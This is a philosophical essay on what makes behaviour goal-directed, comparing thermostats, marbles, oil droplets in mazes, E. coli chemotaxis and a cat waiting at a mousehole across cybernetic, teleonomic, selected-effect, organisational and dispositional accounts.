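The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions were too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a motionless object would "behave" if other things moved around it. He also complained that the 1943 essay never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, a stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a tree has reached a definite correlation with the tree. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

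The essay's reference to signals from the goal makes sense for a ship that emits noise, but not for a goal that does not exist. Nahas notes that Taylor raised the problem of locating every goal in the environment, and that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already discussed a person who hunts for a pin when there is no pin. The hunt is plainly purposeful, though there is no pin to send signals. The thermostat has a milder version of the problem, since a temperature of 20 °C that the room has not yet reached sends no signals either. Engineers avoid this by storing the reference value in the device, but then feedback comes from the room's present state, not from the goal.

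Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their essay. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and then asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human or a set of sensors and controls steered the car. They insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without studying or speculating about the structure of whatever performs it.

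The man on the road should certainly treat both cars alike, but the example does not answer Taylor's question about how to identify the goal, because it begins by stating the car's purpose. Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener now allowed for passive purposeful behaviour in their reply, and included the movement of a compass. A compass needle swings to and fro and settles, just as a pendulum does, so the energy condition no longer excluded the marble from purposeful behaviour.

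Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that the critics mostly attacked the definition's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides relied on an intuitive idea of feedback. That idea was not enough, because someone who only sees that a room's temperature is steady cannot tell whether a thermostat is keeping it steady or the weather has been mild.

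### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Powers proposed finding out which variable a system controls by disturbing it. An experimenter guesses the variable and predicts how much a disturbance would change it if the system did nothing. The experimenter then applies the disturbance and measures the change. If the variable changes about as much as predicted, the guess was wrong and the experimenter tries another. If it changes much less, something must be opposing the disturbance, and the experimenter checks whether the system's own output is doing so. Finally, the experimenter checks that the system can sense the variable, and blocks the sensing to see whether the opposition stops.

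Suppose the thermostat's sensor is in the hall and someone guesses that the system controls the temperature of a bedroom. With the bedroom door shut and its window open, the bedroom cools about as much as it would with a fixed supply of heat, so the guess is wrong. When cold air enters the hall, the temperature there hardly changes because the heater supplies more heat. But if a thick wrapping then keeps the sensor at its old temperature, the hall cools. The loop therefore controls the temperature of the sensor, which is usually close to that of the hall.

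The test changes how one reads behaviour. Powers considers an animal that gets one pellet of food for every n presses of a lever. If it controls its food supply at f pellets an hour, it should press nf times an hour. If the experimenter adds d free pellets an hour, it should press n(f − d) times an hour and stop when d reaches f. He reports that animals do press faster when each pellet requires more presses, and press less when they receive free food. A record of the presses alone would mainly show the experimenter's schedule. Similarly, the heater in the example supplies about 0.19 kilowatts more for every degree of cold outside, which shows how well the walls hold heat but almost nothing about the thermostat.

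A marble in a bowl does well on the early steps of Powers's test. A steady breeze that would blow it across a flat floor moves it only slightly in a steep bowl, so something opposes the disturbance. Only the last step, blocking the system's sensing, excludes the marble, because it has no sensing to block. Flattening the bowl removes the restoring force itself. Powers's test is a good way to discover *what* a control system controls, but it distinguishes control systems from marbles only by requiring a separate signal.

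### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Some cyberneticians hoped to show that a system cannot regulate well without a model of what it regulates. Good regulation would then imply that the regulator contains a model, which no bowl does. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

In their set-up, a regulator responds to a system's state s with an action r, possibly chosen at random, and s and r together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which means making them as predictable as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest good regulator always produces the same action in the same state, so that r = h(s) for some function h. To see why, suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes causes outcome A and sometimes B, and that A is at least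 as common as B overall. Always causing A in that state would make the outcomes more predictable. A good regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state, and if several actions lead to that outcome, the simplest good regulator always uses the same one.

Here "model" means only the function h. Suppose the weather would leave a room at 10, 20 or 30 °C, and a regulator can raise or lower this by 10 or 20 degrees or leave it unchanged. One regulator adds 10 degrees, does nothing or subtracts 10 degrees, respectively, which keeps the room at 20 °C. Another does nothing, subtracts 10 or subtracts 20, which keeps it at 10 °C. Both are perfect by the theorem's standard, although the second keeps the room uncomfortably cold. The theorem also does not show that anything inside a regulator represents the weather. The force on a marble in a bowl is a function of the marble's position, so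 by this standard the bowl would contain a model too. A thermostat fits the set-up poorly, because it responds to the room's temperature and not to the weather that disturbs it. Conant and Ashby considered such control by error inferior, because it can act only once there is some error.

More recent theorems draw stronger conclusions from stronger assumptions. John Wentworth argued in 2021 that a regulator needs a model in a stronger sense if it must store its observations in a limited memory before it learns which of many objectives it must serve. The best memory then holds only the probabilities of the system's possible states. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from its choices. They found no such requirement for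 agents that pursue only immediate goals, which is roughly what a thermostat does.

In 2025, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues proved that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it senses more. This covers many more cases than the 1970 theorem, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's interpretation. The result therefore cannot show that anything inside a thermostat makes it a pursuer of goals.

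### Whose goal is it?

Many people would say that keeping the house at 20 °C is the householder's goal and that the thermostat merely serves it. Nahas quotes a similar distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas, between serving a purpose and carrying one out. For Powers, the difference lies in what sets the reference value. The user sets a machine's from outside, while processes inside an organism set its own. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* makes the same point with cruise control, which has buttons for raising or lowering the speed. A human driver has no such buttons and may slow down, ignore a speed limit or speed up just to annoy a passenger.

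The source of a reference value is a poor guide to whose goal it is, though. Substances from bacteria can trigger a fever by raising the temperature at which the brain holds the body, and the patient shivers until the body reaches it. The cause is external, but the patient's body still regulates its own temperature. Conversely, a thermostat with a clock may lower its own setting every night, but few people would say that this gives it a goal of its own.

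A badly calibrated thermostat helps to separate two meanings of "goal", the purpose people give a device and the state it returns to after a disturbance. If the sensor reads three degrees too low, a house with the dial set to 20 °C stays close to 23 °C. The thermostat is failing by the householder's standard, which can come only from the purpose for which people made and bought it. But when wind cools the house, the thermostat will bring it back to about 23 °C, and an experimenter could establish this without knowing that anyone had wanted 20 °C.

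Nahas would object that the second sense leaves out an agent for whom the outcome is a goal, since the thermostat gains nothing from a warm house. That is a good reason to deny that the temperature matters to the thermostat, but it doesn't change how the thermostat works. If a torpedo loses the noise of its target and turns toward the submarine that fired it, the crew needs to know which sound it is following, not what its designers intended, so that they can stop making that sound.

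## An oil droplet and a bacterium in a chemical gradient

Many biologists have thought that living things have goals of their own, while machines have only the goals people build into them. One way to examine this idea is to compare a living thing with a non-living thing that moves in much the same way. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims toward food, and in 2010 chemists reported that oil droplets could travel through a maze toward a source of acid. Anyone who thinks only the bacterium has a goal must explain what it has that the droplet lacks.

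### Droplets in a maze

Lagzi, Soh and colleagues described the 2010 experiment in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*. Their maze was about 16 millimetres square, with channels 1.4 millimetres wide, according to *Physical maze solvers* (2016), a review of such experiments. They filled it with an alkaline solution and put a lump of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit. After about 40 seconds, the acid had spread enough to make the solution steadily less alkaline toward the exit. They then placed a one-microlitre droplet of mineral oil or another organic liquid, mixed with a fatty acid, at the entrance. The droplets took the shortest route to the gel. Neatorama's *Humans and rats can traverse a maze* (2010) reports that the trip lasted about a minute, and that one droplet went the wrong way twice before getting back on course.

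The droplet moves because of differences in surface tension, the force that pulls a liquid's surface together. Fatty acid leaks out of the droplet and spreads over the surface. In alkaline liquid most of its molecules lose a hydrogen ion, and in that form they lower the surface tension. Closer to the acid more of them keep the ion, so the tension is higher there. Liquid at a surface flows from low tension to high tension, which chemists call Marangoni flow, and this flow carries the droplet toward the acid. Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2014) describe the chemistry this way in *Maze Solving Using Fatty Acid Chemistry*. Lagzi, in *Chemical robotics*, instead gives the main role to the molecules that keep their ion, but the droplet moves in the same direction in both descriptions.

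A simple calculation shows why the droplet takes the shortest route. Let c be the concentration of the molecules that lower the tension. Suzuno and colleagues approximate its pattern by

∇²c = 0,

with c equal to 1 at the entrance and 0 at the exit, and with nothing passing through the walls. Along a narrow channel, this equation makes c fall in a straight line. If two routes of 2 and 4 centimetres join the same two points, c falls by the same amount along both, so it falls twice as steeply along the shorter one and the flow there is stronger. In a dead end c is the same everywhere, so nothing pulls the droplet in.

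Suzuno and colleagues also showed that the moving material needs to contribute very little to finding the route. They put the fatty acid in the liquid and sprinkled grains of dye at the entrance. The dye marked the shortest route in about ten seconds and the longer routes within about a minute. The 2010 droplet does more than the dye because it releases the substance that produces the current, but in both cases the acid at the exit sets the direction. Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, compares this kind of motion to a ball rolling down a hill. The droplet goes to the state of lowest energy and stays there until somebody supplies another gradient.

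Droplets of decanol, an alcohol, look livelier. They wander at random until salt spreads to them, then travel toward the salt and wander again when they arrive. In *Dynamics of Chemotactic Droplets in Salt Concentration Gradients*, Čejková, Novák and colleagues added salt to alternate ends of a small pool four times, five minutes apart, and the droplet changed direction and followed it. When they put 50 micromoles of salt at one end and 10 at the other, both the same distance from the droplet, it went to the larger amount. It did not respond to 5 micromoles, and 100 produced only a brief jerk. Amoebae also lose their direction when a chemical gradient is too steep.

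In the maze, c falls all along the droplet's path, much as V did along the bead's. This is true even where the droplet has to move away from the exit to reach it, which makes the maze seem like a detour test. Unlike V, c depends on where the walls are, because the chemicals have already spread around them. *Physical maze solvers* compares this process to an algorithm that the engineer C. Y. Lee published in 1961, in which a computer numbers every square of a maze by its distance from the exit and then traces a path from each square to one with a lower number. In the droplet maze, diffusion sets the value of c at each point, and those values take the place of Lee's numbers. If someone closed a gate in front of the droplet, it would stay there, like James's filings against their card, until the chemicals had spread by another route.

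### Droplets that avoid dead ends

Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues (2026) removed the signal at the exit in *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets*. Their droplets are about 4 millimetres across and release a polymer that lowers the surface tension of the water. They move away from wherever the polymer is most concentrated. At a junction, polymer builds up in a dead end but spreads out along an open channel, so the droplet tends to turn toward the open channel, often without entering the dead end.

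*Autonomous navigation through the labyrinth* (Bastian, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 droplets ran through a maze with 17 junctions. On average, about 80 per cent took the correct channel at a junction on the first attempt, and the mean time to the exit was 321 seconds. If the choices at each junction were independent, a typical droplet would make three or four wrong turns, and only about 2 per cent would make none. Most droplets still reached the exit, which the paper attributes to their ability to turn around and leave a dead end.

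This is closer to a real detour than anything the 2010 droplet does, because the turn depends on the obstacle and nothing at the exit has marked out the route in advance. However, the droplet moves toward open water, which the experimenters put at the end of the maze, and not toward the exit as such. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that the method works only if the target lies at an open end or in a large reservoir. The droplets would have avoided a target in a small closed chamber.

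Like the droplet, some living cells make the gradient that steers them, but they do it by removing a chemical that attracts them rather than adding one that repels them. *Physical maze solvers* describes epithelial cells, which line the surfaces of the body, in a maze filled with a growth factor that attracts them. A cell absorbs the growth factor around it. The supply in dead ends soon runs out, while more enters through the exit, so the concentration rises along the way out and the cell follows it.

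### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating thin filaments. It runs, meaning it swims in a fairly straight line, for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new, nearly random direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs last longer. In *Robustness and Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Gore describes the result as a biased random walk.

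Suppose that a cell can move only up or down the gradient, that it swims at speed v, and that runs last T₁ seconds on the way up and T₂ on the way down. If we ignore the time it spends tumbling, it moves up the gradient at an average speed of

v(T₁ − T₂)/(T₁ + T₂).

If v is 20 micrometres per second, T₁ is 1.5 seconds and T₂ is 1 second, the cell's average speed up the gradient is 4 micrometres per second. It needs about four minutes to climb one millimetre, although it never deliberately turns toward the food.

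To detect that the concentration is rising, the cell has to compare the present with the recent past. Receptors on its surface do this with the help of two enzymes. Active receptors start a chain of reactions that makes the cell tumble. An attractant makes the receptors less active, so the cell tumbles less. One enzyme, CheR, attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another, CheB, removes the tags, but only from active receptors. If m is the number of tags, a the fraction of receptors that are active, R the rate at which CheR adds tags and B the rate at which CheB would remove them if every receptor were active, then

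dm/dt = R − Ba.

The number of tags stops changing only when a equals R/B, which does not depend on the amount of attractant. Suppose R is 2 tags per second and B is 6, so the cell settles with a third of its receptors active. If the attractant increases and only a tenth of them remain active, CheR adds 2 tags per second while CheB removes 0.6. The tags accumulate until a third of the receptors are active again. Biologists call this return *adaptation*. Without it, a cell might keep swimming or tumbling indefinitely and be unable to respond to further changes.

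The equation also describes a kind of memory. Since the rate of change of m is −B times the deviation of a from R/B, the number of tags reflects the sum of all past deviations. Engineers call this *integral feedback*. A heater also uses it if its power keeps rising while the house is too cold.

In *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, Barkai and Leibler (1997) examined how sensitive such networks are to changes in their chemistry. Their model predicted that a cell would adapt precisely even with unusual amounts of the proteins. In the example, 50% more CheR raises R to 3 and the settled activity to one half, but the cell still returns to this new level whatever the concentration of attractant. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the prediction by varying the amounts of the proteins in living cells. The cells' usual behaviour and adaptation time changed a great deal, but the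 precision of their adaptation did not.

In a related experiment, cells could still follow gradients when all their chemotaxis proteins were increased together, by up to 6.6-fold. The equation helps explain this, since multiplying both R and B by 6.6 leaves R/B unchanged. Adaptation has limits, though, and cells with only one type of receptor adapt noticeably less precisely to one attractant, even at 10 micromoles per litre.

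The feedback loop keeps receptor activity near a fixed value, but it does not regulate food. A well-adapted cell tumbles equally often in rich and poor surroundings. The cell moves toward food because the loop takes a few seconds to adjust to each change.

The bacterium has the separate signal that the marble and the star lacked, because the attractant does not push the cell. This signal can be wrong, as when *E. coli* gathers around methyl-aspartate, which resembles the amino acid aspartate but is useless as food. The acid in the 2010 maze moves the droplet by changing the surface tension and does not indicate the presence of anything else. The separate signal is a substantial difference between the bacterium and the droplet, although the thermostat has one too. Memory is less distinctive, because the 2026 droplets also leave a record of where they have been, but in the water instead of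 inside themselves.

The bacterium does no better than the droplet on the detour test. Both can follow a gradient that leads around a wall. If the wall has pores that let food through but not cells, the bacterium will mostly stay near the wall, where the concentration is highest. Its tumbles may occasionally take it around the edge, but only by chance.

### Teleonomy and evolved programs

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word *teleonomy* for the end-directedness of living things. Okasha explains that the word was meant to mark an objective feature of organisms and to separate it from discredited ideas, such as that evolution itself follows a plan. On this view, natural selection has no goal, but it produces organisms whose growth and behaviour have goals. Pittendrigh's word names what biologists wanted to explain, but we still have to say what makes a bacterium end-directed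 and why the droplet is not.

Ernst Mayr tried to do this by distinguishing *teleonomic* processes from merely physical, or *teleomatic*, ones. The droplet's trip through the maze is teleomatic. Mayr counted a bacterium's movement toward more oxygen as teleonomic, along with the salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. According to Okasha, teleonomic processes on Mayr's account have an endpoint at which they stop and an evolved program that guides them. The program exists before the process begins, so the account doesn't require a future goal to act backwards in time. Mayr thought negative feedback could make a process more precise but was not essential.

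The first feature fits the droplet better than the bacterium. The 2010 droplet stops when it reaches the acid, whereas a bacterium keeps running and tumbling after it reaches a rich patch. Mayr could reply that the bacterium's endpoint is being in the patch, and that only its net movement toward the patch stops. But the same is true of the decanol droplet when it wanders around the salt.

That leaves the program, by which Mayr mainly meant instructions in DNA. He called a program "closed" if its instructions are fixed and "open" if experience can change it, as in animals that learn. *E. coli* has DNA and the droplet does not, but the genes don't direct each run and tumble. The cell responds within seconds, using proteins it has already made, and it could keep doing so for a while even if it stopped reading its DNA. Okasha doubts more generally that a genome is a set of instructions that starts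 and controls everything else, because it reacts to its surroundings and often depends on them to switch genes on.

Nagel also found the notion of an open program obscure, and he argued that Mayr's reason for excluding automatic processes would exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Including the clock makes it hard to exclude the droplet. If a clock has a program because somebody arranged its gears, chemists could say that the droplet has one because they chose its ingredients. Mayr could answer that only an evolved program gives a thing a goal of its own, but the distinction would then depend on the program's history.

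If molecules in a pond happened to form an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell, the copy would have the same DNA, run and tumble in the same way, and adapt to attractants just as precisely. But it would have no ancestors, so its program would not have evolved. Under a strict reading of Mayr's definition, the original pursues food and the copy does not, even though no experiment on the two cells could tell them apart. Without the word "evolved", the definition would include the copy, but Mayr would then need another way to distinguish a program from the droplet's recipe.

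Mayr's account does better with two ordinary cases. Hard rocks outlast soft ones on a beach, and a candle flame keeps itself burning by melting and vaporising its wax. On his account, the rocks and the flame have no goals because they have nothing like a genetic program.

Okasha suggests keeping Mayr's emphasis on what is inside the organism but replacing the program with an inner representation of the goal. A system can pursue a goal by comparing this representation with its actual state and then changing that state. This would explain why deliberate human action belongs in the same class as some animal behaviour. It is less clear that it covers *E. coli*. The methyl groups carry information about the attractant concentration the cell recently encountered, not about where it is going. The nearest thing to a stored target is the ratio R/B, which is a target for receptor activity rather than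 for food.

### Goals and selected effects

Many philosophers explain biological purposes by natural selection, without mentioning programs. A *selected effect* is one that explains, through past selection, why the thing producing it exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but selection favoured them for pumping, so pumping is their function. By the same reasoning, the function of the bacterium's receptors is to help it find food. The droplet has no history of selection, because chemists made it.

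This is an account of functions, and Okasha argues that functions and goals can differ, though they often coincide. Biologists could say that attracting mates is the function of a bird's dance or that it is the dance's goal, and mean practically the same thing. But a goal of behaviour is usually also a goal of the animal. If the goal of migration is to reach a warm place, then that is the swallow's goal too. Functions do not carry over to the animal in this way, so attracting mates may be the function of the dance without being the function of the bird.

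Wright uses light-following plankton to argue that even a single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. Wright described the function, a steady supply of oxygen, as something that accompanies the goal or results from it. Okasha accepts the first possibility but not the second. If reaching the goal causes the benefit, then selection that favoured the behaviour for the benefit also favoured it for reaching the goal, so the goal is a candidate for the function too. The goal and the function are clearly different only when the benefit tends to accompany the goal without being caused by it, as safety from predators may accompany dim light.

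In the laboratory, *E. coli* can also reach an attractant without getting food. Aspartate both attracts and feeds the cells, but they also gather around methyl-aspartate, which gives them no food. Past selection explains why the cells have receptors that respond to such molecules, but to predict where the cells will go, an experimenter needs to know what those receptors respond to.

The copy in the pond illustrates this difference. Its receptors have no selected effects, so they have no function on this account. A defender can reasonably accept this, because the copy has no ancestors that its receptors could have helped. If the copy divides, and selection later favours descendants with good receptors, the descendants' receptors will gain a function, but neither the copy nor its descendants need to swim any differently when that happens. Selected effects therefore explain why receptors exist,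 but they are a poor account of what separates pursuing an outcome from ending up there.

The selected-effects account may also include too much. Most of the old rocks on a beach are hard because the waves have worn away the soft ones. Their hardness explains why they are still there, so resisting waves looks like a selected effect. The usual reply is that selection requires reproduction, and rocks do not have offspring that inherit their hardness. This requirement excludes the rocks, but it would also exclude connections in a brain that persist because they proved useful, which some philosophers want to include. Even if hardness did have a function, nobody would say that the rock was pursuing anything, so the example counts more against selected effects as an account of goals than as an account of functions.

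A flame is an easier case for the account, which correctly implies that flames have no function. A flame can light another candle, but the new flame inherits no feature that makes it better at burning, so flames have not been selected for their effects.

### Activity that maintains itself

Organisational accounts explain purpose by what an organism does now. Living things need a constant supply of energy and use it to rebuild the parts that let them use energy. In *E. coli*, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and the enzymes make material for the membrane. In 2017 the philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich based an account of purpose on this circular dependence. On their view, an organism's activity has a purpose because it helps maintain the organism that the activity depends on.

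Barandiaran and Rama, who build on this work, explain functions in the same way. Pumping blood is the heart's function because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on it, and the heart depends on them. The heart also has a proper rate, which varies with the state of the other organs. This gives a standard for saying that a heart is failing, without referring to the hearts of its ancestors.

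The copy in the pond therefore passes as soon as it starts to maintain itself. Its swimming helps it find food, the food helps it rebuild its receptors, and the receptors guide its swimming. The rocks fail because their hardness resists the waves but does nothing to renew itself.

A candle flame is much harder to exclude. Its heat vaporises the wax it burns and makes hot gas rise, which draws in the fresh air that keeps it burning. The heat and the air current depend on each other, so mutual dependence is not enough to exclude the flame. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish simple structures that need a flow of energy, such as whirlpools, from organisms that make their own components and often their own boundary. The flame makes neither its wick nor its wax, but it does melt a hollow in the solid wax that holds its liquid fuel, so it shapes at least one of the structures it depends on. The difference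 between the flame and the bacterium is very large, but it looks like one of degree.

Hanczyc describes a droplet that is closer to the line between physical attractors and goal pursuit than the flame or the droplets in the 2010 maze. It contains oleic anhydride, which reacts with the surrounding water and drives currents in the droplet. These currents carry the droplet away from its waste and into fresh liquid, so its movement helps sustain the reaction that drives it, for minutes or even hours. But the droplet gradually uses up its fuel and cannot make more, whereas a bacterium can grow and divide as long as it has food.

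Even if self-maintenance separates bacteria from flames and droplets, it may not explain goals. Mayr's salmon is a clear example of an animal with a goal, yet Pacific salmon die soon after they return to their stream and spawn, so the journey does nothing to maintain the fish that makes it. If the goal were explained by how the journey maintains the population, it would depend on a larger system, and it would be unclear why it belonged to the fish. Conversely, a bacterium's membrane helps maintain the cell without pursuing a goal.

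Barandiaran and Rama think more is needed. They describe a goal as a *transient* attractor, which an organism's own activity sets up for a time, and they set three conditions for behaviour that pursues it. The organism must start the action in relation to the goal, adjust it or switch strategy when something interferes, and end it in a suitable way, by registering success or giving up. The goal must also fit into a network of other goals and habits. A single habit can maintain itself, which they compare to a river deepening its own bed, but it can succeed or fail for the organism as a whole only as part of such a network.

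These conditions capture something the bead and the marble lack, since nothing in a bowl creates its lowest point and later removes it. But the conditions are hard to meet. *E. coli* does not start swimming when it detects food or stop when it reaches it, and Barandiaran and Rama connect this kind of behaviour with nervous systems and muscles. On their full account, the bacterium probably has purposes in the way a heart does, but not in the way an animal looking for food does.

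### Is there one thing to find?

These difficulties may arise because goal-directed processes have nothing important in common. Mayr and Nagel assumed that goal-directed things form a *natural kind*, a class whose members share some real feature that science can discover, as all samples of gold do. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt this.

Biologists constantly use the word "function", but outside neuroscience and psychology they seldom use "goal-directed". The processes that are supposedly goal-directed are also very different. They include a tadpole's growth into a frog, a salamander's regrowth of a limb, a salmon's journey and somebody's writing of an article, and knowing how one works tells us almost nothing about the others. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, so we may group these processes together only because they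 all remind us of somebody trying to do something.

The droplets are some evidence for that tendency. People readily describe them as having gone astray, and Lagzi writes that such systems could be used to imitate a primitive intelligence. But a bias toward seeing goals does not imply that there are none, just as seeing faces in clouds does not imply that there are no real faces. The variety of mechanisms is also a weaker objection than it seems, because physically different systems can work in the same way. Proteins in *E. coli* and electronics in a heater have almost nothing in common physically, yet both can carry out integral feedback, and an engineer who understands one can predict a good deal about the other. The stronger part of Okasha's argument is that nobody has yet found a pattern that includes tadpoles, salmon and authors but excludes marbles.

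Okasha concludes that goal-directedness can be a natural kind only if goal-directed processes share something internal, most plausibly a representation of the goal. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, propose instead to describe goal-directed activity first and look for its mechanisms afterwards. They argue that if philosophers build a mechanism into the definition, they settle in advance what biologists ought to investigate. For example, some birds inherit their songs and others learn them, so a definition based on Mayr's genetic program would fit only the first group.

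In their description, such activity can go right or wrong. An organism has to act accurately and in time when action is needed, and not act otherwise. Blood should clot at a wound, for instance, and not in a healthy artery. The cells that start a clot respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes to the blood, rather than to the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a *marker*. Something else can resemble the marker when the condition that matters is absent, which is why organisms make mistakes and why mimicry works. Many different molecules could have served as the marker, as long as they were reliable.

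Markers are a more precise version of the separate signal, and they fit the bacterium well. Aspartate is a marker for places with food, and a cell that gathers around methyl-aspartate has made a mistake. The copy in the pond would make the same mistake, so the marker approach does not obviously depend on history. The 2010 droplet has no marker, since the acid acts on it directly. The 2026 droplets are a less clear case, because a build-up of polymer is a fairly reliable sign of a dead end. But nothing could go wrong for these droplets, since one that stays in a dead end fails only by the standards of the people who built the maze.

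The standard of correctness therefore matters as much as the marker. For the cases they analyse, Hill and colleagues take this standard from survival, and treat it as uncontroversial that organisms have survival goals, such as getting food and avoiding predators. That is a sensible starting point for research on blood clots, but it assumes part of what the comparison with the droplet was supposed to explain, namely why staying alive is a goal for a bacterium when continuing to burn is not a goal for a flame.

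## A cat waiting at an empty mousehole

A cat crouches in front of a mousehole all evening, and nothing comes out. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this example in 1963 against theories that define goal-directedness by behaviour. Most people would say the cat is waiting to catch a mouse, but that evening it shows neither plasticity nor persistence. The marble is the opposite case, since it shows both and seems to have no goal.

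In the theories that Scheffler criticised, whether a system is goal-directed depends on how similar systems have behaved before. Other cats have caught mice after crouching at holes, so this cat could count as goal-directed too. As Tugby recounts, the philosopher Lowell Nissen called these "trial and success" theories and objected that they don't account for goals that nobody reaches. Scientists can search for a chemical element that does not exist, and earlier successes won't show what they are looking for.

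If a theorist stops requiring success, Scheffler's second problem arises, because crouching at a hole fits many goals. The cat might be after a mouse or a bird, or waiting for somebody to bring a bowl of cream. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who sometimes cried at night without waking his parents. The baby might have wanted milk, a cuddle or somebody to play with. If having a goal consists in reaching it in various ways, and the baby reached nothing, then there would be no fact about what he wanted, not even one his parents couldn't discover.

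Nagel and others who held the system-property view could not reply that the cat *intends* to catch a mouse, because they wanted to explain goals without appealing to intentions.

### What the cat would have done

The most promising way to repair the behavioural theories is to add statements about what the cat would have done. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, turned when it turned and caught it. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield saw in 1976 that the theories needed statements of this kind, which philosophers call *counterfactuals*. They don't mention goals or intentions, and they can be true even when no mouse appears.

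The repair treats the cat's goal much like the fragility of a glass. Fragility is a *disposition*, a property that concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions, so a glass can be fragile all its life without breaking. Philosophers have often tried to define dispositions by counterfactuals. Tugby shows that these attempts faced the same difficulties as the counterfactual theory of goals, and that critics of that theory had often found the counterexamples first.

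On the simple analysis, a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it received the stimulus. For example, a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. In 1994 C. B. Martin described a machine, the electro-fink, that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. No current would flow, so the analysis implies that the wire is not live, even though it is live until the conductor touches it. Philosophers now use *fink* for anything that removes a disposition just when the stimulus arrives.

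Tugby's fink for the cat is an owner who would produce salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, so the counterfactual is false, yet until then the cat was waiting for a mouse. Nissen had published similar cases in 1981. In one, a person wants to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock. In another, a person wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as the lift began.

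David Lewis revised the analysis of dispositions in 1997 to deal with finks. Finks usually work by changing something inside the object, so Lewis's analysis considers what would happen if that part stayed the same for long enough. Roughly, a thing has a disposition at time t if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it underwent the stimulus at t and kept B until a later time t′, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. Tugby's version for the cat adds that the cat keeps certain psychological and physical properties until t′. The salmon would change those properties, so the case is no longer a counterexample.

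This helps less with the cat than with the wire, because we can say what makes a wire live without mentioning what would happen if a conductor touched it. A cat's brain has to change for the cat to notice a mouse and pounce. If we require too much of its brain to stay the same, the cat can't react, and if we require too little, the salmon is still a counterexample. If we choose what to hold fixed by asking what makes the cat want the mouse, we assume the goal that the analysis was supposed to explain.

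### Antidotes and mimickers

Lewis's revision also does not cover cases where nothing inside the object changes. In 1998 Alexander Bird gave the example of a pile of uranium, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction above a certain mass. If boron rods, the *antidote*, absorb the radiation, there is no chain reaction, although the uranium itself does not change. In Tugby's version for goals, a bird of prey lives where its prey casts odd shadows that disorient the bird. It keeps its eyesight, skill and hunger, but it would not catch the prey.

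A *mimicker* produces the response without the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes an annoying noise when struck, and a neighbour who hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile. Tugby compares the dish to a bird of prey that the philosopher Douglas Ehring described in 1984, which regularly misses slightly and wounds its prey instead of killing it. If we judged the bird's goal by what it would do, wounding would count as its goal.

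Tugby also treats the bowl of cream as a case of mimicry. If somebody put down cream, the cat would go after it as persistently as after a mouse, so the counterfactual theory implies that the cat is crouching in order to get cream. The comparison with the dish is inexact because the neighbour breaks the dish, whereas the cat's own liking for cream would send it to the bowl. The cat therefore really is disposed to pursue cream, as it is to pursue mice, birds and probably salmon. Its response to each of these foods would show what it likes, but not which of them explains why it is crouching at the hole now.

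### Excluding obstacles

Woodfield considered adding that the outcome would have occurred if there had been no obstacles. This would exclude the salmon, the shadows and the pulled muscle, but it requires a definition of an obstacle. No one could list everything that might come between a cat and a mouse. If an obstacle is anything that would prevent the outcome, the condition becomes trivial, because every outcome occurs unless something prevents it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl would climb out if gravity and every other obstacle were absent, so by this standard it has the goal of leaving the bowl, as well as every other possible goal.

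Specifying ideal conditions does not solve the problem, because we already have to know the goal to choose the conditions. Scheffler also described a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. Tugby supposes that it is freezing outside, so that if somebody opened the door, the dog would feel the cold and decide to stay. We could call this weather less than ideal only by assuming that the dog wants to get out, since warm weather would be of no use to a dog that was pawing at the door to sharpen its claws.

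David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a different way to handle exceptions. On their account, a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a *suitable proportion* of the cases in which it meets the stimulus, so a glass can be fragile even if it would survive some falls. This also explains the salmon case, because in most of the ways a mouse could appear, no owner would be standing there with a better meal. Unlike the simple analysis, the account allows for a clumsy cat that hunts mice but misses most of them.

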